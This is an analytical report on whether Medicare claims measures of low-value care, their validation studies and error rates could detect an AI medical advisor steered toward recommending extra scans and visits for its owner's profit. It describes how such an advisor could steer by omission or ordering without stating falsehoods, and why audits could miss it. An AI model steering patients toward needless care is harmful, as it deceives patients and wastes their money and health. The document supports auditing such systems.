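# Can measures of low-value care detect AI advisors biased toward recommending more medical services?

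## Low-value care, supplier-induced demand and what a biased AI advisor would do

Low-value care is medical care whose expected benefit to the patient is too small to justify its harms and costs, such as a scan that will almost certainly find nothing useful. Health services researchers have developed several ways to count such services. Economists have long debated supplier-induced demand, the idea that the people who sell medical care also create some of the demand for it. Both groups had human doctors in mind, but patients and clinicians now also take advice from AI advisors, systems that recommend tests, treatments or referrals. The companies behind these systems may earn more when patients use more services. The question is whether existing methods would detect an AI advisor that quietly recommends too much care because someone profits.

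At least one hospital group already runs an advisor of this kind. Pennic (2026) reports in *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* that Atlantic Health, in New Jersey, and the company K Health added a chatbot called PatientGPT to the hospital group's patient portal in August 2026. The chatbot draws on a patient's medications, chronic conditions and history. When its triage indicates a need for care, it offers an appointment with Atlantic Health's own virtual doctors, sometimes within the hour. Pennic says clinicians defined the decision pathways, and reports no sign of bias. However, a slightly lower threshold for recommending care would send more visits to Atlantic Health, and patients would have no way to notice.

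### A patient with back pain

A 40-year-old woman whose lower back has hurt for ten days might ask an AI advisor whether she should have an MRI scan. The pain runs down one leg. She has had no accident, fever, weight loss or cancer, and her leg strength and bladder function are normal.

Doctors would call her case uncomplicated because she has no red flags, which are facts in a patient's history or examination that raise suspicion of a serious cause. Medical opinion on such patients is well settled. *Acute Low Back Pain* (Earwood, Doles and Russell, 2025), a review for family doctors, advises that most people with acute low back pain need no imaging unless they have red flags or a recent injury. *Low Back Pain*, a guide from the American College of Radiology (ACR) to which scans suit which patients, rates eleven imaging procedures for a patient like her, from a plain X-ray to a whole-body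 PET scan. It rates all of them "Usually Not Appropriate", with or without leg pain like hers.

One more fact about the patient can reverse the answer. The ACR would rate an MRI "Usually Appropriate" if her doctor suspected cancer, an infection or cauda equina syndrome (compression of the nerves at the base of the spine). It gives the same rating when symptoms have persisted through six weeks of treatment and the patient is a candidate for surgery.

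An unnecessary MRI wastes money and can also harm the patient, even though it involves no radiation. Worn discs and joints show up on nearly everyone's scans, including those of people who feel fine. Kara, Turgut and Kızılay (2026) note in *Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests* that such chance findings lead to anxiety, further low-value care and even unnecessary surgery.

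### Definitions, and who applies them

Writers on the subject use "overuse" and "low-value care" almost interchangeably, though the definitions differ slightly. Hofmann (2025), in *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare*, defines overuse as services whose potential for harm exceeds their potential for benefit. The definition of low-value care that he cites is wider and also includes services whose added cost brings no proportional benefit. The difference matters a little for the woman with back pain, because someone could argue that the direct harm of one MRI is tiny and that reassurance is worth something, in which case much of the objection rests on cost. *Limit, lean or listen?*, a paper on how to reduce such care, defines low-value care partly by the available alternatives and the patient's own preferences. Under that definition, two careful auditors could disagree about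 her scan because only one of them gives weight to how much she wants it.

The best-known lists of doubtful services come from Choosing Wisely, a US campaign that the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) Foundation began in 2012 to encourage patients and clinicians to discuss which tests and treatments are necessary. According to the ABIM Foundation's *Choosing Wisely®*, the campaign started with 45 examples from nine specialty societies and grew to more than 700 recommendations, more than 80 societies had joined by 2023, and the foundation no longer maintains the recommendations.

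A list of low-value services has to be matched against real patients. This can be done with claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to an insurer, which carry codes for diagnoses and services but little clinical detail. A claims-based measure is a rule that flags a billed service as probably low-value from those codes alone. *Measuring low-value care* (Winter, 2015) describes a rule for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, that flags back imaging when it comes with a diagnosis of low back pain. The method is cheap and covers millions of patients. But a doctor who asks about fever and finds none will record that in the notes, not on the bill, so the rule cannot use it.

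Appropriateness criteria, such as the ACR's, are expert ratings of whether a service suits a precisely described type of patient. A reviewer then has to work out which description fits the patient, which takes more information and still leaves room for judgement. Kara and colleagues applied rules based on three guidelines to 147 requests for lower-back MRI scans at a hospital in Türkiye, and also asked two AI models to judge each request. The share of requests found inappropriate ranged from 57.8% to 72.1%, depending on how they were judged.

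Red flags are a good place to look for this kind of slippage. Kara and colleagues used a fairly strict list and found a red flag or a neurological warning sign in only 5.4% of their patients. *When Is Imaging Appropriate for a Patient With Low Back Pain?* has a longer list, which includes being over 50, fatigue and pain at rest as red flags for cancer. An advisor using the longer list could find a reason to scan a great many people and cite a source each time.

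### Error, over-caution and steering

Suppose the advisor tells the woman that an MRI would be a sensible way to rule out anything serious. Why might it do so?

The advisor may simply have made an error. Perhaps it treated her leg pain as grounds for an immediate scan, which the ACR ratings contradict, or misread an old entry in her record. An advisor that makes scattered mistakes will also tell some people who need a scan to wait.

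Over-caution is a consistent lean towards too much care with no commercial interest behind it. Human doctors supply plenty of examples. Hofmann describes an asymmetry in which professionals fear overlooking a disease more than they fear doing too much, and he points out that people rarely blame them for the extra test. Zadro and Maher (2022), in *Overview of the Drivers of Low-Value Care*, list fear of malpractice suits and a culture of "more is better" among the causes, next to payment per service and the influence of industry. An AI system could plausibly pick up the same lean from the medical writing in its training data, or from developers who worry about the one missed tumour. (Fear of a lawsuit is a money motive of a sort. But it does not depend on who sells the scan, so it belongs with over-caution.)

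Steering is advice shifted by the interest of whoever pays for, owns or deploys the advisor. An advisor could steer without saying anything false, for example by leaving out that most episodes of back pain clear up by themselves, or by mentioning the scan first and the exercises last. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a Mount Sinai experiment in which placing a labelled drug advertisement before a case raised the share of AI answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

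Some cases fall between these categories. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that when researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. A commercial interest shaped what users read, but unless the providers paid for, owned or deployed the chatbots, this is closer to error, because the chatbots gave too much weight to marketing material.

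Error, over-caution and steering can all produce the same advice to rule out anything serious, and lead to the same scan for the same patient, so we cannot distinguish them by counting scans or adding up costs. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports a large excess, but over-caution would explain it as well as steering would. The distinction matters because a developer can correct an error or retrain an over-cautious model, whereas a steered advisor may be working as its owner wishes.

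### What economists mean by induced demand

Economists call the human version of steering supplier-induced demand. *Studying supplier-induced demand in healthcare* (Zavras, 2025) gives the usual definition: care beyond what patients would have chosen if fully informed, brought about by the supplier who advises them. Patients depend on the doctor's knowledge, and the doctor's income can depend on what care they choose.

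The economist Thomas McGuire defined supplier-induced demand more narrowly, counting only influence that goes against the doctor's own view of what is best for the patient (Dzampe and Takahashi, 2021, *Competition and physician-induced demand in a healthcare market with regulated price*). Most of the influence doctors have on patients is what patients come for. A doctor who sincerely believes in early scans does not induce demand by McGuire's definition, even if many needless scans follow, but might well do so by Zavras's, because a fully informed patient would have declined them.

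McGuire's definition of supplier-induced demand lets an auditor distinguish steering from over-caution, but only if the auditor knows what the advisor believes is best for the patient. This is hard to establish for a doctor, and for an AI system it is unclear what would even count as its own view of the patient's interest. A workable substitute is to compare the advice the system gives when someone stands to earn from the answer with the advice it gives the same patient when no one does. A difference would suggest steering, and the auditor would not have to determine what the system believes.

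In McGuire's model, doctors also limit how much demand they induce, because misleading patients makes them uncomfortable (a "psychic cost"). They stop when the extra income from inducing demand no longer makes up for the extra discomfort. An AI advisor has a limit of this kind only if its developers have built one in.

### What an audit must show

To establish that an AI advisor steers patients towards more services, an audit must show that patients receive excess care, that the advisor caused it, and that a financial interest explains it. Each of these can be true without the others.

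Detecting excess depends on how well a measure distinguishes justified services from unjustified ones. Its sensitivity is the share of unjustified services it flags, and its specificity is the share of justified services it does not flag. According to reviews cited by Kara and colleagues, roughly a third of spinal imaging is inappropriate. An illustrative set of 1,000 scans could therefore include 300 unjustified ones, and the measure applied to them might have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

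| | Unjustified scans | Justified scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 630 | 690 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The measure's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is 77% (240 of 310). The total of 310 flags is close to the true figure of 300 only because the 70 false alarms roughly offset the 60 misses. The predictive value also depends on how common the problem is. If only 50 of the 1,000 scans were unjustified, the same measure would flag 40 of them along with 95 justified ones, and just 30% of its flags would be correct. Designers can tighten a rule to avoid false alarms, but MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, warns that a tighter rule may miss some of the inappropriate care. The Medicare measures therefore come in a broad and a narrow version.

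Suppose the number of flagged scans rises from 310 to 350 after an AI advisor is introduced. Fifty extra unjustified scans would produce this increase, since the measure flags 80% of them. So would 400 extra justified scans, of which it wrongly flags 10%, if the advisor had begun to find patients with clinical red flags whom doctors used to miss. An analyst who knew the measure's sensitivity and specificity exactly could tell these explanations apart by total volume, which would be 1,050 scans in the first case and 1,400 in the second. In practice, sensitivity and specificity are estimates, and they may change with the mix of patients.

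Even solid evidence of excess care does not show what caused it. At the hospital in Türkiye, about two-thirds of the requests failed the ACR-based rule, and those requests came from doctors in a neurosurgery clinic. If an AI advisor had then been introduced there, the rate of needless scans would already have been high before it gave any advice. People who ask a chatbot about an MRI may also already want one. Auditors need to know what the same patients, or very similar ones, would have done without the advice, and the most reliable way to find out is to give the advisor to some of them at random. Testing the advisor's answers directly is much easier, but it shows only what the system recommends. The Mount Sinai team, for instance, did not examine whether the altered answers changed any prescriptions.

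The influence of a financial interest also has to be shown separately. The natural tool is an incentive contrast, which keeps the patient's need the same and changes only the advisor's financial interest. Economists' tests for induced demand look for situations that come close to this among doctors. With software, an auditor can create the contrast by submitting the woman's case twice, once where the advisor's owner also owns the scanner and once where it does not. An over-cautious advisor should recommend the MRI both times, and should recommend services that earn its owner nothing just as readily. A steered advisor should favor the services that earn its owner money.

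The incentive contrast can detect steering even when none of the recommended care is excessive. In the advertising experiment, the models often shifted their recommendations between clinically appropriate drugs, which a measure of low-value care would not have detected. But the contrast would not reveal a financial motive if a company discovered that its model was over-cautious, worked out that the extra scans were profitable, and left the model unchanged, because the advice would be the same whoever owned the scanner. Proof of the motive would have to come from the company's records of what it knew and why it left the model alone.

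## The Medicare claims measures of low-value care

Many of the claims-based measures in use today go back to one study. Schwartz, Landon, Elshaug and two co-authors (2014) wrote 26 rules for spotting low-value services and ran them on a year of Medicare claims. Schwartz's dissertation, *Measuring Health Care Quality and Value* (2015), sets out the rules in full. An auditor checking whether an AI advisor had increased low-value care would probably start from these rules or their successors.

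### From lists to billing rules

The team collected doubtful services from Choosing Wisely, the US Preventive Services Task Force (a panel that grades screening tests and other preventive care), British and Canadian agencies that assess treatments, and the medical literature. They kept a service only if it was relevant to Medicare patients, if the evidence against it predated 2009, and if a bill would show the main facts needed to tell probable waste from justified use. The last requirement ruled out many services. For example, a scan for a blood clot in the lung is wasteful when the doctor has little reason to suspect a clot, but a bill does not record how strongly the doctor suspected one.

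They then turned each remaining recommendation into a rule a computer could run. The rules could use the procedure code, the diagnosis codes on the same bill, the patient's age and sex, the place and date of the service, and earlier bills, which gave a partial medical history. Some rules were broader than the original recommendations. Choosing Wisely had advised against routine lung function tests before heart surgery, and the team extended this to tests before many low- and intermediate-risk operations.

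The team ran the rules on the 2009 claims of 1,360,908 people aged 65 or over. They came from a random 5% sample of traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. The team priced every flagged service at the national median so that regional differences in payment would not distort the comparison. It then multiplied the totals by 20 to estimate national figures. The price of a scan included items that usually come with it, such as contrast dye, but not any further tests that the scan led to.

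Each rule has a broad and a narrow version. For back imaging, the broad version counts every imaging study billed with a diagnosis of low back pain. The narrow version counts only studies done within six weeks of the first back pain diagnosis, and excludes any billed with a diagnosis that could justify imaging, such as cancer, injury, tuberculosis, fever, weight loss or neurological impairment. Both versions divide the count by the number of people in the sample, including those without back pain. The rate for the year was 12.4 studies per 100 people under the broad version and 4.5 under the narrow version.

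If the woman with ten days of back pain were 70 instead of 40 and had the MRI, both versions of the rule would probably flag it. But *Analysis of Physician Variation in Provision of Low-Value Services* (Schwartz, Jena and colleagues, 2019) used a later form of the rule that also excludes any scan with a diagnosis of radiculopathy, the nerve-root problem that doctors often diagnose when pain runs down a leg. If her doctor entered that code, this later form would not flag the scan, although the ACR would still rate it inappropriate. The narrow version would also miss the scan if she had it two months after her first visit, even if she had tried no treatment.

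### How much the version matters

The broad versions flagged at least one low-value service for 42% of the people in the sample in 2009, compared with 25% for the narrow versions. The difference in spending was proportionally larger. Services flagged by the broad versions accounted for 2.7% of Medicare's spending on hospital and medical care, and those flagged by the narrow versions accounted for 0.6%. Schwartz's figures for individual services show where the difference comes from.

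| Service | Per 100 people, broad | Per 100 people, narrow | Spending, broad ($ million) | Spending, narrow ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging for low back pain | 12.4 | 4.5 | 226 | 82 |
| Stress test for stable heart disease | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2,065 | 212 |
| Stent or balloon procedure for stable heart disease | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2,810 | 212 |
| Cervical cancer screening at 65 or over | 7.0 | 6.5 | 120 | 111 |
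| Bone cement for a spinal fracture | 0.3 | 0.3 | 199 | 196 |
| All 26 services | 80.4 | 33.4 | 8,451 | 1,941 |

The two heart services, stress tests and stents, account for about two-thirds of the drop in spending. The broad rules flag them in anyone who has had a diagnosis of heart disease or angina for at least six months. The narrow rules require a past heart attack, because doctors sometimes code other kinds of chest pain as angina. The results for cervical cancer screening and bone cement procedures barely change between versions, because the patient's age or the procedure itself mostly determines whether the service counts as low-value.

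An auditor who wanted a result that did not depend on the analyst's choices could use only services whose counts change little between the broad and narrow versions of a measure. But the advisor's owner may make its money from the other services. An audit of a company that sells heart scans, for example, would have to use the measures that vary most. The company could fairly object that the broad version includes patients who needed the test, and a critic could fairly reply that the narrow version misses much of the waste. Schwartz says the narrow rule for back imaging "probably excluded many low-value studies".

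The team could not tell which version was more accurate, because they had no independent judgement of each service to compare with the flags. They inferred which version was more sensitive from the clinical criteria they had applied. At a minimum, an audit should choose both versions before anyone sees the results, and report both.

### Whether low-value services rise and fall together

Twenty-six services are a tiny part of medicine, so the team checked whether they could represent the rest. They grouped the rules into six categories, such as imaging and cancer screening, and estimated how often services in each category were used in every US hospital referral region, an area whose residents mostly use the same hospitals. They adjusted the estimates for age, chronic illness, local income and other differences between patients.

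Regions that used more of one kind of low-value care tended to use more of the others. Five of the six categories correlated positively with one another, with coefficients from 0.14 to 0.54 and an average of 0.33. Imaging and heart procedures correlated most strongly. The exception was the sixth category, other surgery, which contained only the bone cement procedure and a type of knee operation.

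Schwartz and colleagues thought the pattern mattered because it suggested common causes. If the same habits or incentives cause many kinds of waste, a few measurable services can help track low-value care that claims do not reveal. They considered whether regional differences in how doctors record diagnoses could create a false correlation. But cancer screening and preoperative testing, whose measures make little use of diagnosis codes, also correlated, at 0.32.

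The correlation between categories of low-value care is weaker among the organisations that might deploy an AI advisor. Schwartz, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) applied 31 rules to 3,137 medical groups and other provider organisations. The average correlation between categories was 0.19, so an organisation's rate in one category accounts for less than 4% of the variation in another.

The pattern also might not hold for AI. A doctor's habits and method of payment may affect everything the doctor orders, but a steered advisor would favour its owner's services, so a low rate of needless blood tests would not show that it recommends few needless scans. An overcautious advisor would not favour particular services in this way, so the pattern across categories could be more useful to an auditor than the total.

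### Later indices

In *Choosing wisely: prevalence and correlates of low-value health care services in the United States*, Colla and colleagues (2014) wrote their own rules for 11 Choosing Wisely services, ran them on Medicare claims from 2006 to 2011 and combined the results into one score for each region. Winter reports that MedPAC ran the original 26 rules on 2012 claims. MedPAC (2017) later described an expanded set of 31 rules, again in two versions.

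Several US states and large buyers of health care use a commercial program, the Milliman MedInsight Health Waste Calculator, which sorts services into wasteful, likely wasteful and not wasteful. Its rules can be very long. For example, it classifies an antibiotic for a simple cold as wasteful only if the patient has none of 4,705 diagnosis codes. Mafi, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending*, applied 32 of the program's 48 measures to 21 million Medicare patients and counted only the services it classified as wasteful. The share of patients who received at least one such service fell from 36.3% in 2014 to 33.6% in 2018.

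In 2018, about two-thirds of that total of 632.7 wasteful uses per 1,000 people came from preoperative blood tests, opioids for back pain, and antibiotics for respiratory and ear infections. Imaging for acute low back pain contributed 2.0 uses per 1,000. If AI advisors had doubled the number of these scans across the country that year, the total would have been only 0.3% higher. The actual total fell by 3.8% between 2017 and 2018, so someone watching it would not have noticed the extra scans.

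The back imaging figure also shows how much rates can differ between two careful definitions. Schwartz's narrow rule gave a rate of 45 back imaging studies per 1,000 people in 2009, more than twenty times the rate Mafi and colleagues found in 2018. Both rules are meant to count early scans in patients without red flags. The study populations differed somewhat, but a real fall of that size in nine years is implausible, so most of the gap must come from differences between the rules.

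Ganguli, Morden and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Value Care at the Actionable Level of Individual Health Systems*, scored 556 health systems, each of which joins at least one hospital with a group of doctors. They measured 41 services, most of them with the Milliman program, by calculating the share of eligible patients who received each one. Their composite score averages the shares for the 28 most widespread services and expresses each system's result as a distance from the mean. Averaging shares keeps the services with the most patients from dominating the score as they dominate a simple count. The researchers could also rank systems by name, which is useful because a hospital group such as Atlantic Health would normally introduce an AI advisor across its whole system.

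However, a health system can score well because it lacks the equipment for some services. A hospital that isn't equipped to thread a catheter into the heart, for example, cannot perform that procedure needlessly. Ganguli and colleagues therefore recalculated the score using only the 23 services that need no special facilities. An auditor would need to take the same precaution if a hospital bought a scanner the year it introduced an AI advisor.

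In a July 2026 study, researchers at the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) compared 7,089 internists' scores on the board's knowledge assessment (LKA) with the care of nearly 900,000 Medicare patients. ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) reports that 28.6% of the patients of the highest-scoring quarter of doctors received at least one of 25 low-value services in a year, against 31% for the lowest-scoring quarter. For imaging, the figures were 13.2% and 13.8%. The board has an interest in showing that its assessment matters, and more knowledgeable doctors may differ in other ways. But the gap is small even if knowledge explains all of it. Biased AI advice that raised the rate by two percentage points would look much like a change from more knowledgeable doctors to less knowledgeable ones.

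### Scores for individual doctors

An auditor might prefer to compare doctors who use an AI advisor with colleagues who do not. This comparison needs scores that reflect how each doctor practises, not just chance or the mix of patients.

A 2019 study by Schwartz and colleagues covered 41,773 general practitioners and internists and 17 low-value services. In the raw data, doctors at the 90th percentile had 3.5 times as many low-value services per patient as doctors at the 10th. The ratio fell to 2.0 after a statistical model removed the effects of small samples, patients' characteristics and region. Among doctors in the same organisation, it was 1.6. Measured as variance, the differences within organisations were less than a fifth of the raw variation.

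The study also looked at whether doctors had received payments from drug or device companies. Doctors with any such payment provided 1.9 more low-value services per 100 patients each year than other doctors in their region, but only 0.4 more than colleagues in the same organisation. The average was 33 per 100, so the link was weak, perhaps because the 17 services were mostly tests and scans, which a drug company would not pay a doctor to order. A general index of low-value care is a poor way to detect a financial interest in one product.

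The study describes the spread among doctors as a group, and a particular doctor's score can still be unreliable. Statisticians define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between doctors:

reliability = variance between doctors ÷ (variance between doctors + variance due to chance)

*Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* (Song, Kannan and colleagues, 2022) studied 8,788 specialists in five US metropolitan areas, leaving out doctors with fewer than ten relevant patients. It treated reliability above 0.7 as high and 0.4 to 0.7 as acceptable. A reliability of 0.7 means that 30% of the variation is noise. For cardiologists' use of stress tests in stable heart disease, average reliability was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the area.

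Stress tests are a favourable case for reliable measurement, because cardiologists often decide whether to order one and differ greatly in how often they do. In the five areas, the fifth of cardiologists who ordered the fewest tests averaged 5 to 7 per 100 patients a year, and the fifth who ordered the most averaged 22 to 37. A general practitioner orders few early back scans, so chance would account for more of the variation in those scores. A highly reliable score can still be unfair, because a cardiologist whose patients are sicker in ways that the bills do not show will receive a bad score year after year.

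Doctors who provide a lot of low-value care could also distort a comparison of doctors. *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan* reports that 10% of the primary care doctors in a Japanese database provided nearly half of the low-value services. If a few such doctors happened to adopt an AI advisor early, the advisor would seem to cause overuse that began before they adopted it. The Japanese study used electronic health records, but the same problem would arise with claims.

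### Auditing an AI advisor with claims

The best argument for using claims is that they record, at national scale, the care patients received rather than what an advisor recommended. *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data* adds that claims are widely accessible and cover all services relevant for billing. An auditor could also obtain them without help from the company that built the advisor, and could examine claims from the years before the advisor was introduced.

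Organisations' scores are steady enough that a sudden change would stand out. Among the 3,137 provider organisations, the correlation between low-value care in 2010 and in 2011 was 0.95, after the researchers allowed for chance. The measures have also detected the effect of a financial incentive. In 2012 Medicare began the Pioneer programme, which rewarded 32 organisations for keeping their patients' total spending below a budget. Schwartz compared their patients with other Medicare patients before and after the change, and found that low-value care fell modestly in the first year, most of all in organisations that had provided a lot of it. An AI advisor that pushed in the opposite direction might cause a similarly detectable rise.

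*Primary Care Practice Telehealth Use and Low-Value Care Services* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach to examine whether rates of low-value care changed differently in practices that used telehealth more. Bills identify telehealth visits, but they rarely record that anyone consulted an AI advisor. For a product like PatientGPT, an auditor could instead use the date the hospital group introduced it. A public chatbot that people use at home has no such date, and patients in any comparison group would be using chatbots too.

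Claims do not reliably identify even the human who made a decision. Most studies assign each patient to the doctor or organisation that provided the largest share of the patient's primary care. *Sources of Low-Value Care Received by Medicare Beneficiaries and Associated Spending* (Chant, Crawford and colleagues, 2023) instead traced 8.4 million low-value services to the clinicians named on the bills. Only about 2.2 million, roughly a quarter, came from the patient's assigned primary care doctor within the health system. Chant and colleagues caution that the clinician who ordered a service may not have been the main decision-maker. If a chatbot persuades the woman with back pain to ask for an MRI and her doctor agrees, the bill will name the doctor.

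The measures also miss most low-value care. Mafi and colleagues cite estimates that it accounts for 10% to 20% of US health spending. If that holds for Medicare, Schwartz's broad rules capture 14% to 27% of low-value spending, and the narrow ones 3% to 6%. *Developing indicators for measuring low-value care* reports that, of 824 Choosing Wisely recommendations from four countries, researchers could measure only 17 in hospital admissions claims. An advisor could steer patients towards hundreds of other services without affecting any of these measures. The Medicare studies also leave out most people under 65, including the 40-year-old with back pain.

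Even when a service is on the lists, the billing codes can conceal that it was low-value. Kim and Fendrick (2025), in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, estimated that 47 low-value services cost Medicare and its patients $4.4 billion a year. They warned that if Medicare stopped paying for such services, providers might change the codes, for example by billing a head scan after fainting as a scan after a fall. Software that both advised on the scan and drafted the bill could make that change routinely.

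Kim and Fendrick published their estimate in August 2025, using claims from 2018 to 2020. The original study came out five years after the care it measured. With the same delay, a national study of PatientGPT's first full year, 2027, would appear in 2032, probably long after the underlying model had been retired. An insurer could analyse its own claims much sooner, but the results would cover only its own members.

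The hardest problem for an auditor may be that an AI advisor can change how many people see a doctor. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 members. Each year 1,000 of them see a doctor about back pain, and 120 of those have a low-value scan. An advisor then persuades another 500 members with mild back pain to make an appointment, and 40 of them have a low-value scan.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members who see a doctor about back pain | 1,000 | 1,500 |
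| Low-value scans | 120 | 160 |
| Scans per 100 back pain patients | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Scans per 100 members | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The number of needless scans has risen by a third, yet the rate among back pain patients has fallen. Schwartz's back imaging rule avoids this error by dividing by all members, but some other measures do not. In the index of 556 health systems, for instance, the denominator for needless spinal injections includes only patients with at least two diagnoses of low back pain, so extra visits for mild pain would enlarge it.

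The 500 extra appointments would not count as low-value care under any of the 26 rules, even if most were pointless. For a hospital group whose chatbot books patients with its own doctors, those appointments may be the main source of extra income. They could also improve the group's score, because researchers assign patients to whichever organisation provides most of their primary care. Healthy people who saw only the group's virtual doctors would be added to its denominator, lowering its rate of low-value services. Schwartz and colleagues noted a similar distortion among human doctors, who may appear to have more patients than they do if they schedule more follow-up visits.

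## Why claims measures flag justified care

A service may have a good reason that doesn't appear on the bill, only in the doctor's notes or in something the patient said that nobody wrote down. Researchers can learn how often this happens by reading flagged patients' charts, but they have done so for only a few services. *Adverse Events and Hospital-Acquired Conditions Associated With Potential Low-Value Care*, a study of Medicare patients, used published overuse rules and acknowledged that nobody had checked them against medical charts.

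### What the charts showed

*Measuring Overuse With Electronic Health Records Data* (Isaac and colleagues, 2018) examined 13 Choosing Wisely services at Atrius Health, a group of about 900 doctors in Massachusetts. A program flagged cases by searching the coded parts of the electronic records, such as diagnoses, medication lists and laboratory codes. Two internists and a research assistant then read the notes for 200 flagged cases of each service, looking for anything that would have justified the service.

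The results varied widely by service. For bone density scans in women under 65, the notes contained a further reason in only 3% of cases. For sinus infections that doctors had treated with antibiotics or investigated with a CT scan, the notes contained one in 22.5% of cases, on top of the 9.5% in which the program had already found one. Removing those patients cut the apparent rate of overuse from 92% to 61.9%. For back imaging, the program alone found a possible justification in more than half of the sample.

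Bills contain less information than these coded records, and one of Medicare's own measures did much worse. Medicare used it to score hospitals on brain CT scans for emergency patients who had a headache but no injury. Schuur, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Assessment of medicare's imaging efficiency measure for emergency department patients*, read the records of 748 visits in which Medicare had labelled the scan inappropriate and found a documented justification in 623. Hospitals' official scores also had almost no correlation (0.11) with what their charts showed.

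*Validity of an Administrative Claims-Based Measure of Low-Value Carotid Revascularization* (Navarro, Han and colleagues) tested a rule for operations and stents that open a narrowed neck artery. The rule flags the procedure if the patient had no coded stroke or neurological symptom in the previous year. Patients' medical charts confirmed 11 of the 48 flags.

| Service | Flags checked | Flags confirmed | Positive predictive value |
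|---|---|---|---|
| Brain CT for headache | 748 | 125 | 17% |
| Procedure on a neck artery | 48 | 11 | 23% |
| Screening colonoscopy | 137 | 47 | 34% |
| Lower-back MRI | about 34 | about 23 | about 68% |

The colonoscopy figures come from a rule that its designers deliberately made cautious. Saini, Powell and colleagues, in *Developing and Testing an Electronic Measure of Screening Colonoscopy Overuse*, compared the rule's flags with the charts of 2,915 patients in the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system, which treats former US military personnel. The rule caught 47 of 240 unjustified colonoscopies, a sensitivity of 20%, and wrongly flagged 90 of the 2,675 justified ones, a specificity of 97%. Those 90 made up about two-thirds of all the flags, because justified colonoscopies outnumbered unjustified ones by eleven to one. Saini and colleagues concluded that false positives were unlikely,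 which is true only in the sense that any one justified colonoscopy was unlikely to be flagged.

In *Development and validation of a new ICD-10-based screening colonoscopy overuse measure*, Adams, Kerr and Dominitz (2023) report that a successor measure has a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 99%. Even so, they estimate that only 33% of its flags would be correct in ordinary use.

The billing rule for back MRIs failed in a different way, by missing most of the inappropriate scans. *Evaluating Two Measures of Lumbar Spine MRI Overuse* (Avoundjian, Gidwani and colleagues, 2016) examined 146 scans at a VA hospital system in California. The rule flagged 23% of them, whereas reviewers with the full chart judged 59% inappropriate. It caught only 27% of the inappropriate scans (its sensitivity) and correctly left 82% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Its flags were right more often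 than those for the other services mainly because so many of the scans were inappropriate.

### The facts that bills leave out

Symptoms are probably the most damaging omission from claims data. Guidelines support a heart stress test in the two years after a stent if the patient has symptoms of a blocked artery, and rarely otherwise. *Patient Symptoms and Stress Testing After Elective Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Kini, Parks and colleagues, 2022) covers 916 VA patients who had such a test. Trained staff read the patients' records and found chest pain, breathlessness or similar symptoms in 730, no symptoms in 65, and no clear answer in 121. A claims rule that flagged all of these tests as low-value would have been right for between 7% and 20% of them, depending on how many of the unclear cases had no symptoms.

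Whether a service is wasteful can also depend on earlier findings. A colonoscopy after three years may be wasteful if the last one was normal, but sensible if the last one found certain polyps or failed because the bowel was not clean. The bill does not give the number and type of polyps. It also does not show how narrow a neck artery is, which the reviewers needed to know to judge the procedure. To avoid this kind of error, Kim and Fendrick did not count a prostate cancer blood test in a man of 70 or over as low-value if he had had a raised result before, or a personal or family history of the disease. But a claims rule can apply such an exception only if somebody has entered a code for it.

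Claims measures often flag justified care because the reason for it is missing from the billing data. In the headache study, 489 of the 623 justified scans had a reason that Medicare's rule accepted but that appeared only in the chart. More thorough coding would have removed those flags. The other 134 had a reason that was on the researchers' own list of accepted indications but not in Medicare's rule, so the rule would have flagged them however carefully the hospital coded.

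For back pain, the codes that matter are those for red flags, the diagnoses that justify a scan. *Agreement Among Measures Examining Low-Value Imaging for Low Back Pain* (2021) compared three published rules, including Schwartz's, on 1.8 million privately insured patients. The rules identified almost the same patients as having back pain and as having had a scan, but they differed in which diagnoses counted as red flags. All three rules flagged only 56.3% of the patients whom at least one flagged. Schwartz's rule excluded 338,250 patients whom the other two did not, largely because its red flags include codes for fatigue, nerve-root pain, anaemia and fever.

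### What errors do to a comparison

An auditor usually compares two groups, such as patients whose doctors use an AI advisor and patients whose doctors do not, and so may not need every flag to be right. However, errors that affect both groups alike cancel out only in part.

Let *p* be the true share of orders that are unjustified, *se* the measure's sensitivity and *sp* its specificity. The measure correctly flags a share *se* of the unjustified orders and wrongly flags a share 1 − *sp* of the justified ones:

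flagged share = se·p + (1 − sp)(1 − p) = (1 − sp) + (se + sp − 1)·p

The term (1 − sp) is the same in both groups, so it disappears when the auditor subtracts one flagged share from the other:

difference in flagged shares = (se + sp − 1) × difference in true shares

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the factor is 0.7. If 10% of orders are unjustified without the advisor and 12% with it, the measure flags 17.0% and 18.4%. The true gap of 2 percentage points shrinks to 1.4, which can hide steering because the auditor would need about three times as many orders to distinguish the gap from chance. If the true shares are equal and the error rates are the same with and without the advisor, the flagged shares differ only by chance.

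Real measures can shrink the gap much more, multiplying it by 0.16 for the older colonoscopy rule and by 0.09 for the back MRI rule. Under the back MRI rule, a rise of 2 points in needless back scans would appear as a rise of less than 0.2 points.

An auditor who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (flagged share − (1 − sp)) ÷ (se + sp − 1)

This turns 18.4% back into 12%, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed specificity. An auditor who assumed 0.88 instead of 0.90 would estimate 9.4%, which is lower than the true share among doctors without the advisor.

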